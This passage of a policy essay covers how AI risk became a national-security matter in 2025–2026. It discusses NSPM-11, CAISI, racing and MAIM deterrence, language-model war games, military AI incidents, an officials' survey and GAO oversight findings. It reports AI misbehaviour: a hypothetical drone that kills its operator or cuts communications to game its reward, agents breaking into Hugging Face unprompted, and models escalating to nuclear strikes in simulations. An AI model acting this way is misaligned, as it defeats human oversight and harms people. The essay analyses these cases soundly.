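Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, and with it the duty to report test results. The memorandum remained in force until 5 June 2026, when the White House replaced it with NSPM-11. Earlier that spring, Anthropic's Mythos had shown such strong hacking skills that the administration reconsidered, in what CIO Dive calls "a striking about-face".

The result was the executive order that Trump had declined to sign in May. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, which technology executives and some of the president's advisers thought too long. The version he signed on 2 June, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using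 it to create a licensing system. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The White House finished the framework at the start of August, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

| Measure | Under Biden | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training and safety tests | Compulsory | Duty revoked in January 2025 |
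| Civilian tests before release | Voluntary, led by Commerce's institute | Still voluntary; the administration stopped the institute publishing its assessments in June 2026 |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA told to develop them | NSA also sets the threshold and applies it |
| Nuclear misuse tests | Energy Department told to develop them | Memorandum rescinded; no replacement order in the public 2026 texts |
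| Yearly reports to the president | Required from Commerce and Energy | Requirement rescinded |
| Joint testing taskforce | Set up in November 2024 | Still active in May 2026 |

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials disagree about how much this changed. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, while Trump brought it in-house. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the 2024 memorandum had already given the NSA its own cyber tests. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from caution first to speed first.

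Horowitz seems right about the aim of misuse testing, and Nguyen about who is in charge of it. NSPM-11 also gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The new documents contain no equivalent of the old memorandum's tests for discrimination and threats to free expression, although NSPM-11 forbids agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

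The voluntary system could miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. But the administration can act without a developer's consent. By early July it had imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and made Anthropic suspend access to a model. It also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the outcome of the Anthropic case depended on a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, and the institute's tests seem to have made little difference.

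### The institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Three days earlier, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Kyle said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and closer ties with the defence ministry's research laboratory.

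The institute's work changed less than its name. It had tested models for cyber and biological misuse from the start, and it continued to study loss of control. That July it made a substantial commitment to the researchers' central problem by launching the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended objectives.

The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reports Lutnick's complaint that people had justified censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Yet the new priorities were mostly matters of national security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed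 Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation because the institute's core mission would continue (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw it as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The institute's later work partly supports both views. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also began work on standards for AI agents, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). But it also took on the more competitive task of comparing Chinese models with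 American ones. In autumn 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

CAISI has struggled mainly because it lacks money and authority. It has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, while the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. Neither institute can force a company to act on its findings, but British ministries appear to make more use of their institute.

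### Why racing can look prudent

The second argument for treating AI as a security matter is that if advanced AI improves weapons, intelligence and the economy all at once, the country that leads in AI could dominate the others. A government that expects this has good reason to hurry, even if it would rather everyone went slowly. Even Biden's memorandum, which devoted pages to safety testing, warned that without "responsible speed" the United States risked losing ground to its competitors.

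Two sensible governments can end up in a race that neither wants. Suppose two countries are trying to build a decisive AI system. A careful project has a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous accident, and a hasty one has a 10 per cent chance. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has an even chance of finishing first, but a hasty country beats a careful one 90 per cent of the time. Each government values finishing first at 100, a safe victory by its rival at 20, and a disaster at zero. The table shows the average result for one government.

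| Our choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| Hasty | 83.0 | 54.0 |

If both are careful, for instance, each expects 0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 58.8. Each government does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry, and each expects 54.0, less than if both had been careful, while the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent.

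The conclusion depends on the numbers. If hasty development had a 50 per cent chance of disaster, or if each government valued its rival's victory at 90 instead of 20, haste would be the better choice only against a hasty rival. The two governments could then agree to be careful, provided each could check that the other was complying. Whether officials see any point in negotiating with China therefore depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they fear China's success.

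Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a fuller version in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. They found that knowing how far the other teams had got could make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut back on safety. Checking a rival's precautions, by contrast, may calm a race.

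Real governments also have more choices than this. They can take precautions that cause little delay, and they have reason to, because a system that nobody can control is a poor weapon. The competition between America and China is also not all about one decisive invention. If AI's military benefits come gradually and spread quickly, finishing first is worth less, so hurrying makes less sense.

### Deterrence by sabotage

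*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed restraining such a race through mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

They reasoned that a country that built superintelligence and kept control of it could overpower all the others. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Either way, its rivals would have reason to stop the project. They might start by spying on it and then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on its data centres and power supply, and as a last resort they could bomb them. A government that expected this would see little point in trying to seize a decisive lead.

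Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the great powers were already roughly in this situation. They wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing which responses would follow which provocations, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. They also proposed keeping advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists, much as governments guard nuclear material, and making more chips in the United States. In November 2024, a congressional advisory commission had recommended a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought deterrence was a reason for America not to start one in secret, because China would notice so large a project and might attack it.

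In the numerical example, a country facing a careful rival raises its expected payoff from 58.8 to 83.0 by hurrying. If the rival could wreck the hasty project and then finish its own safely, sabotage would have to succeed about 38 per cent of the time to make haste unattractive. This calculation assumes that the rival attacks the right project, loses nothing by doing so and does not start a war.

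Critics have questioned each of these assumptions. An early missile attack is fairly easy to recognise, but a decisive AI project may look much like a commercial one. A few important ideas in researchers' heads could matter more than another data centre. Most of the researchers Field and his colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to keep their best research systems for internal use, which would make it even harder for a rival to know when to act. A government that waits for proof may act too late. This makes vague red lines riskier than they were in nuclear deterrence, where a defender of MAIM could argue that they worked.

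Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers can copy a model to another site, so destroying a data centre may only delay the project. Governments that fear sabotage would want to hide, bury and scatter their data centres, but the proposal depends on those data centres staying visible and vulnerable.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Mutual assured destruction discourages anyone from attacking first, because the victim can still retaliate. MAIM relies on attacking before a project succeeds, so it rewards acting early on uncertain intelligence. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were among those who doubted the nuclear comparison.

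MAIM is more useful as a warning than as a plan. It gives leaders reason to expect that a rival would resist their pursuit of dominance, but much less guidance on how to respond to an ambiguous report about a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

A month earlier, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd had set out the wider problem in a RAND paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They considered whether AGI might produce a sudden decisive weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, or help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might also act on their own in ways that people could not control. The race to build AGI might itself cause instability, even if nobody succeeded, because governments act on what they believe their rivals are about to achieve.

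Mitre and Predd warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. A country that speeds up its own work to avoid facing a decisive weapon may have less time to make sure it can control what it builds. Keeping models secret protects them from thieves and terrorists but also makes rivals more suspicious. They did not claim to know whether AGI was close, and wanted a strategy that would work either way. That probably makes theirs the most useful form of the rivalry argument for defence planners, who have to prepare for many things that may never happen.

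### Did "safety" lower military standards?

Political scientists call what happened to AI in these years "securitisation". *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes this as a process in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and the government gains room for exceptional measures. Wæver was wary of the process because it takes issues out of ordinary political debate. A classified threshold for dangerous models, set by an intelligence agency, is an exceptional measure of this kind.

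Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI safety organisations helped cause this shift, and that it will make the armed forces less safe. They say AI companies borrowed respected engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", without the rigour behind them, a process they call "safety revisionism". Google DeepMind, for example, described using a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness. In engineering, society or a regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets that limit. A defence official who sees the term may assume that someone has set such a limit and shown that the system meets it.

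Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection to general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular design of aircraft for particular conditions, and no test could certify "vehicles" in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles or hacking exercises is weak evidence that it can safely help choose targets. They say the Pentagon went wrong with Task Force Lima, which it set up to assess generative AI, by testing general capabilities instead of following established safety practice. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", and little is public about how that unit tests systems.

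They are right about the tests, and official documents support them. The 2024 memorandum expressly excluded the government's own military systems from the institute's work. Their account of the cause is less convincing. Most of their evidence concerns companies' proposals and policy language, and it doesn't show that a weapon passed a weaker test because of what AI safety researchers wrote. The Pentagon kept its system safety standard and its directive on autonomous weapons. Its January 2026 strategy overrode the safety researchers' concern by accepting "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Fear of China may have weakened military assurance independently of any new definition of safety.

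Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that putting security ahead of safety will damage both, since an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses that cause accidents. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by calling for military AI to be robust even "outside intended operating conditions". Such a requirement would have been useful for the Patriot at Dhahran. But the memorandum does not set a tolerable failure rate.

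### What the security argument gained

Supporters of the security approach can point to the change in Trump's policy. His administration had dismissed compulsory safety reports as a burden on innovation, yet sixteen months later it wanted to examine new models before their release. It also kept the American institute created under Biden, which it could easily have closed along with the rest of his AI policy. In June 2026 a House committee considered a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million.

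The word "security" is at most part of the reason for the new order. Lutnick had already put cyber and biological risks at the centre of CAISI's work in June 2025, a year earlier. The change in between was Mythos's ability to hack. Officials may have responded to that evidence, and would perhaps have done so whether the work was called safety or security. In Britain, the government committed an initial £100 million to the institute's predecessor in 2023, when people still spoke of safety.

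The approach also overlooks what a model might do unprompted, because the 2026 order bases its threshold on hacking ability, which shows only what a person could do with the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July without anyone asking them to attack it. A cyber benchmark might have shown that the model was powerful, but not that it would go beyond its test. The 2023 order had at least listed evasion of human control among the dangers, and the 2024 memorandum had called for tests of harmful autonomous behaviour.

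Secrecy makes such omissions harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres that already work for the Pentagon under security clearance assess the standards, while the government keeps the final decision. It also calls for published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. Outside assessment would take time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff.

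## War games, military incidents and the views of defence officials

Misuse tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, but commanders may care more about what it would advise them to do. Since 2024, researchers have studied such advice through war games, which armed forces have used since the nineteenth century to train officers and try out plans. Officers could judge these experiments without learning the vocabulary of AI safety. In 2026, they could also judge real incidents from the war with Iran.

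### War games played by language models

For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in war games: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Meta's Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis, and each model played ten from each starting point, for a total of 150 games across the five models.

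The researchers gave every action a score for severity. A nuclear strike added 60 points, other violence 28 and military posturing 4, while a peaceful gesture subtracted 2. Scores tended to rise with all five models, sometimes suddenly, and no model reliably de-escalated. Countries built up their arms even when the game began without a crisis. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, which once produced the reasoning that its country had the weapons and so should use them.

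Popular accounts made the war-game results sound worse than they were. According to Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, almost all the models preferred to "use firepower indiscriminately". That is a fair description of GPT-4-Base, but a military staff is unlikely to be given an untrained model.

Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford. She and Max Lamparth then led *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared language models with people. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played a two-move game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models played the same game. The models' choices matched the experts' on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model.

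The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or first had the model write out a discussion among the players. These imaginary players hardly argued with one another. Describing them all as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they decided. A military staff that used such a model to play the enemy in a rehearsal would see much the same behaviour however carefully it described the real enemy.

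Both studies used models that are now old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and more than 300 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

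In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for battlefields. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models could also make concessions or surrender, but none did. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but took stronger action than it had announced once the conflict grew. GPT-5.2 was restrained and unsuccessful in open-ended games, but was far more aggressive and won more often in games with a known final turn.

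### Do the prompts cause the escalation?

A sceptical officer could reply that the researchers set up the games in a way that encouraged war. They invented the crisis, listed nuclear strikes among the options and told a model to play a head of state. A model that has learned from thrillers and Cold War strategy might continue the story in the expected way.

The three designs give this objection partial support. Rivera's neutral starting point counts against it, because the models escalated without a crisis to respond to. But the invented countries still had rivals and ambitions, and the scoring was lopsided, since it took two peaceful gestures to offset one act of posturing and thirty to offset a nuclear strike. Payne's menu of options did not force the models to escalate either, because it included concessions and they never chose one. However, a deadline transformed GPT-5.2's behaviour,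 as one would expect if the objection were right.

The choice of model mattered as well as the scenario. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base behaved very differently in Rivera's games even though they received the same prompts. *Human vs. Machine* is the most informative of the three designs for separating the two effects because people faced the same scenario as the models. The scenario may well explain the actions that people and models both chose, but something about the models must explain the differences. Payne had no human players for comparison, so his games can't show that generals would have been more careful with nuclear weapons.

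The best evidence for the objection is *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), in which Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reran an earlier study's war game with two simple changes that a user without technical training could make. The changes substantially reduced escalation, and Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to keep language models out of national security work were premature.

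I think the objection is mostly right about the cause, but that cause is less reassuring than the objection implies. An officer who asks a chatbot for options in a real crisis is also writing a prompt, probably in a hurry, and nobody will have tested that wording. If a deadline or a change in the instructions can make a cautious model aggressive, its advice is unreliable. The games are weak evidence of misalignment, though. A model told to win a confrontation may just be following that instruction, and if it can detect that the scenario is a game, there is no reason for it to treat the deaths as real. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds scenarios on proliferation and arms control, where restraint is more often the natural answer.

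### The Air Force drone story

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. It earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. When its trainers began to deduct points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

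Newspapers around the world reported that this had happened in a simulation. The Air Force denied having run any such test. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military and the Air Force had never tried it, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

A small example shows that the reasoning in the story is sound. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, but its operator forbids three of the strikes.

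| What the drone does | Sites destroyed | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, with no rule against it | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Kills the operator, with a 50-point penalty | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the communications tower | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator worse than obeying him, but does not reduce the drone's incentive to destroy the tower. A better rule would give points only for strikes that the operator has approved, so that silencing him earns nothing. Even then, the drone would gain from anything that made him approve more strikes. Showing him misleading pictures, for example, would be specification gaming, as with the robotic arm.

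To behave like this, a real drone would have to learn by trial and error in a simulation where it could attack the operator and the tower, and it would have to attack them many times in full view of the engineers. A drone that only follows programmed rules, or only recognises targets, could not learn this behaviour. Hamilton's story is therefore a fair explanation of why researchers worry about badly chosen objectives, but it is not evidence about any weapon. It probably also did the researchers some harm with military audiences, many of whom must have first heard of misalignment through a story that the Air Force then had to deny.

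### The Chinese ship

The best-known real case came from the war with Iran. In spring 2026 a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to their four sources, armed US personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

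The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications to reach its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting that format. The second use may therefore have done as much damage as the first, because it removed the signs that would have made a reader suspicious.

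On the available evidence, the chatbot was unreliable rather than misaligned. It gave a wrong answer, and nobody has suggested that it was pursuing an objective of its own. Chatbots arguably learn to give confident, satisfying answers instead of true ones, which would be a mild form of misalignment, but nobody outside the government can check whether that happened here. CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product.

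The analyst misused the tool but presumably meant no harm. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project takes this view in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. He notes that the program was not an autonomous weapon and was not designed for targeting, and says the analyst probably should not have used it this way.

Weak procedures let the mistake get as far as it did. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that officials and analysts knew of no single set of guidelines for using such tools, and that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Some officials said the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. Expectation may also have played a part, as it did on the Vincennes. The United States was at war over Iran's nuclear ambitions,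 so people were ready to believe that a ship was full of nuclear components.

All the accounts of the incident come from CNN's anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence responded to CNN's questions. The Western Journal attributes the account to the Department of War but quotes no statement from it. One source said the false report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding that never took place.

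The case was also used to argue against people who worry about superintelligence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger. He has a point about attention, but the remedies for the two dangers overlap a good deal. A chatbot that invents a cargo and a model that hides its objectives both call for independent tests and for people with time to check the output.

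### The school at Minab

A far worse mistake happened on 28 February 2026, when American missiles hit a primary school on a former military base in Minab, Iran. They killed 157 people, about 123 of them children, according to United Nations investigators cited by The Western Journal. It also cites a Bloomberg report that officials in the Pentagon's internal review blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven.

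In May the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports. That may be true, but a person can approve every strike and still depend on software for nearly everything he knows about the target. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wrote in June that xAI's Grok had helped American forces to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. Many people would have shared that work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target. Stanley was defending the value of Elon Musk's data centres at the time, so he had reason to play up Grok's part.

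Software is not always worse than the alternative. Lynch compares Minab to the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which resulted from bad map information and involved no AI. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually save civilians. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan, which found that about half of those it examined resulted from mistaken identification. His argument depends on AI identifying targets better than people do, which would have to be measured under real war conditions.

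Military readers learned of these incidents more directly than the public did. In a poll by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, reported by Mother Jones, only 8 per cent of Americans said they had heard a lot about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran.

### A survey of national security officials

The fullest record of defence circles' views is a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology published on 2 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported its most striking result, about losing control of AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

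The institute invited 350 people and 111 completed the survey, most online and 16 in interviews. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and White House staff, and 87 per cent had worked for the US government. The percentages below are shares of those who answered each question.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; middle half of answers 15–75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
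| Chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050 | One in four said at least 10% |
| Arrival of systems like AGI | 63% expect them by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
| Could operators detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits? | 48% "depends entirely on implementation"; 26% difficult or impossible |
| Three greatest AI threats to US security | Misuse by adversaries 72%; automated disinformation 51%; weaknesses in AI systems' cybersecurity 39%; people gradually ceding decisions to AI 39% |
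| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| Ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |

The median respondent gave AI a one-in-three chance of operating outside human control, yet only a quarter of respondents put the chance of a global catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Many of them must therefore expect a loss of control that people survive and perhaps reverse. This is closer to the broad sense of "loss of control" than to the narrow one, since the broad sense can include an agent that breaks out of its test environment. The officials were also not necessarily more worried than the AI researchers whose median was 10 per cent, because the researchers were estimating the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

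In another widely quoted result, 61 per cent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they would accept. That includes anyone who estimated the risk at 2 per cent and would accept 2 per cent. Since most estimates were below 10 per cent, the result mainly shows that many officials would tolerate very little risk of a global catastrophe.

The sample is the main weakness. The institute recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. More than 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 per cent named technology as their speciality, compared with 35 per cent for defence. Officials who had never given AI much thought, probably the great majority, had little chance of being asked. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people interested in AI risk. In the foreword,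 however, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, present the results as the view of a community. They say that the sample size was meant to prevent bias, but a larger sample from the same networks would have had the same bias.

The share of respondents who had served in the Defense Department is also slightly smaller than reports suggested. Forty-seven per cent of those *with government experience* had served there, which is about 45 people, or four in ten of the whole sample.

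The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the respondents were not reacting to that news. Defence specialists who accepted the possibility of losing control of AI still ranked other dangers higher, with misuse first, as in polls of the public. The top risk they saw in military uses was AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow, a worry that the National Security Commission on AI had already raised in 2021.

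The answers about nuclear weapons are probably the safest to generalise from, because respondents agreed almost completely and other work supports their view. Shanahan had argued the year before, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), that only human leaders should make launch decisions. Respondents agreed much less about non-nuclear weapons. Only 56 per cent would ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation, even though the group leans towards caution. They also disagreed about how to approach risk in general. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" to innovate, while others wanted to put resources into arms control.

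### Whether officers trust AI

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who studies drone warfare, has run survey experiments with colleagues on serving officers, a group that policy surveys tend to miss. In one, which he described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023, officers at the Army and Navy war colleges judged imaginary AI systems that differed in whether they supported tactical or strategic decisions and whether a person supervised them. Officers trusted AI more when a person supervised it. They were often willing to support systems they did not trust, apparently because they thought the United States needed them to keep up with its rivals.

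If officers will support systems they distrust, that weakens the argument, often made to the armed forces by safety advocates, that the Pentagon should invest in safety because a lack of trust would hold back military AI. The Defense Science Board in 2016 and CNAS ten years later both expected distrust to have this effect. However, officers' answers about imaginary systems may not predict their behaviour. The analyst in the Chinese ship case seems to have trusted a chatbot too much rather than too little.

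### Senior officials reject a slowdown

When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Pentagon's leaders answered within days. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink described AI as a race the United States cannot lose, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report in Népszava that draws on Politico. MeriTalk reports that on 23 September Stanley said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", while granting that any new technology carries risks. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz report that President Trump was asked that month whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. He said he had none, and that his concern was failing to win.

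These statements fit the Pentagon's January strategy, but they do not fully address the proposals. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. He had also called on Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate an international agreement, and Amodei called for global cooperation in his essay. Neither wanted America to stop for good while China carried on. Stanley's objection applies better to the period before any agreement, and to the possibility that China would sign one and cheat.

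The officials' position is also compatible with much of what the survey found. Someone can believe that AI has a one-in-three chance of escaping human control and still think the danger would be greater if China built it first. The respondents leaned towards caution when asked to balance speed against safety, but most of them had never had to defend a government's policy or no longer did.

The number of people using AI is a more immediate reason for care. Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI before its launch. If one user in 100,000 passed on a serious false report in a given week, there would be twenty such reports that week. The Defense Science Board had made a similar calculation about Patriot batteries in 2005. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the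 armed services committee, said that the Pentagon could be very good at assessing risks like these, but had so far avoided the responsibility.

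## What Congress and the Pentagon have done since 2022

On paper, the Pentagon had accepted much of that responsibility four years earlier, when it issued the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022. The document turned the department's ethical principles for AI into 64 efforts for its staff to carry out. Congress has since added further duties. It is harder to find out how much of this work has been done.

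### The 2022 plan, four years on

The plan follows six "tenets" that the deputy secretary of defense set out in a 2021 memo. They cover oversight, users' trust, testing and monitoring throughout a system's life, the requirements it has to meet, cooperation with allies and industry, and training. The tenets are only guidance. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

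GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department had therefore finished just over half of them in almost four years. The count is a crude measure because it gives trivial and important efforts equal weight.

In February 2026, the Pentagon division in charge of responsible AI had three employees, though it was authorised to have ten, and the department had more than 300 AI projects. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other seven posts while the AI office was being reorganised under the research and engineering arm.

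A working council meant to help different parts of the department with responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy writing guidance on generative AI and helping with risk management across the government. That is also safety work, so the gap seems to have resulted more from too few staff than from indifference. But four parts of the department told GAO that they had run into problems during those months that more cooperation could have eased.

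GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Most projects had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign because it shows the teams had looked for them. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. This is probably the most worrying answer, since a system can fail when conditions change, as the Patriot did at Dhahran. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from.

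The Pentagon agreed to give the council a formal charter and address the staff shortage. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the review came out.

The Pentagon carried out a 2022 GAO recommendation by issuing a fuller AI strategy in 2023. But two other past recommendations have stayed open so long that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. One was to define which organisations are responsible for working together on AI. The other was to put someone in charge of identifying the department's AI workforce and set a deadline for the work, which the Pentagon still had not finished after four years of planning.

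### A strategy that rewards speed

The January 2026 strategy gave the same office quite different priorities. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents to help commanders with tasks from planning campaigns to striking targets. Another gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models.

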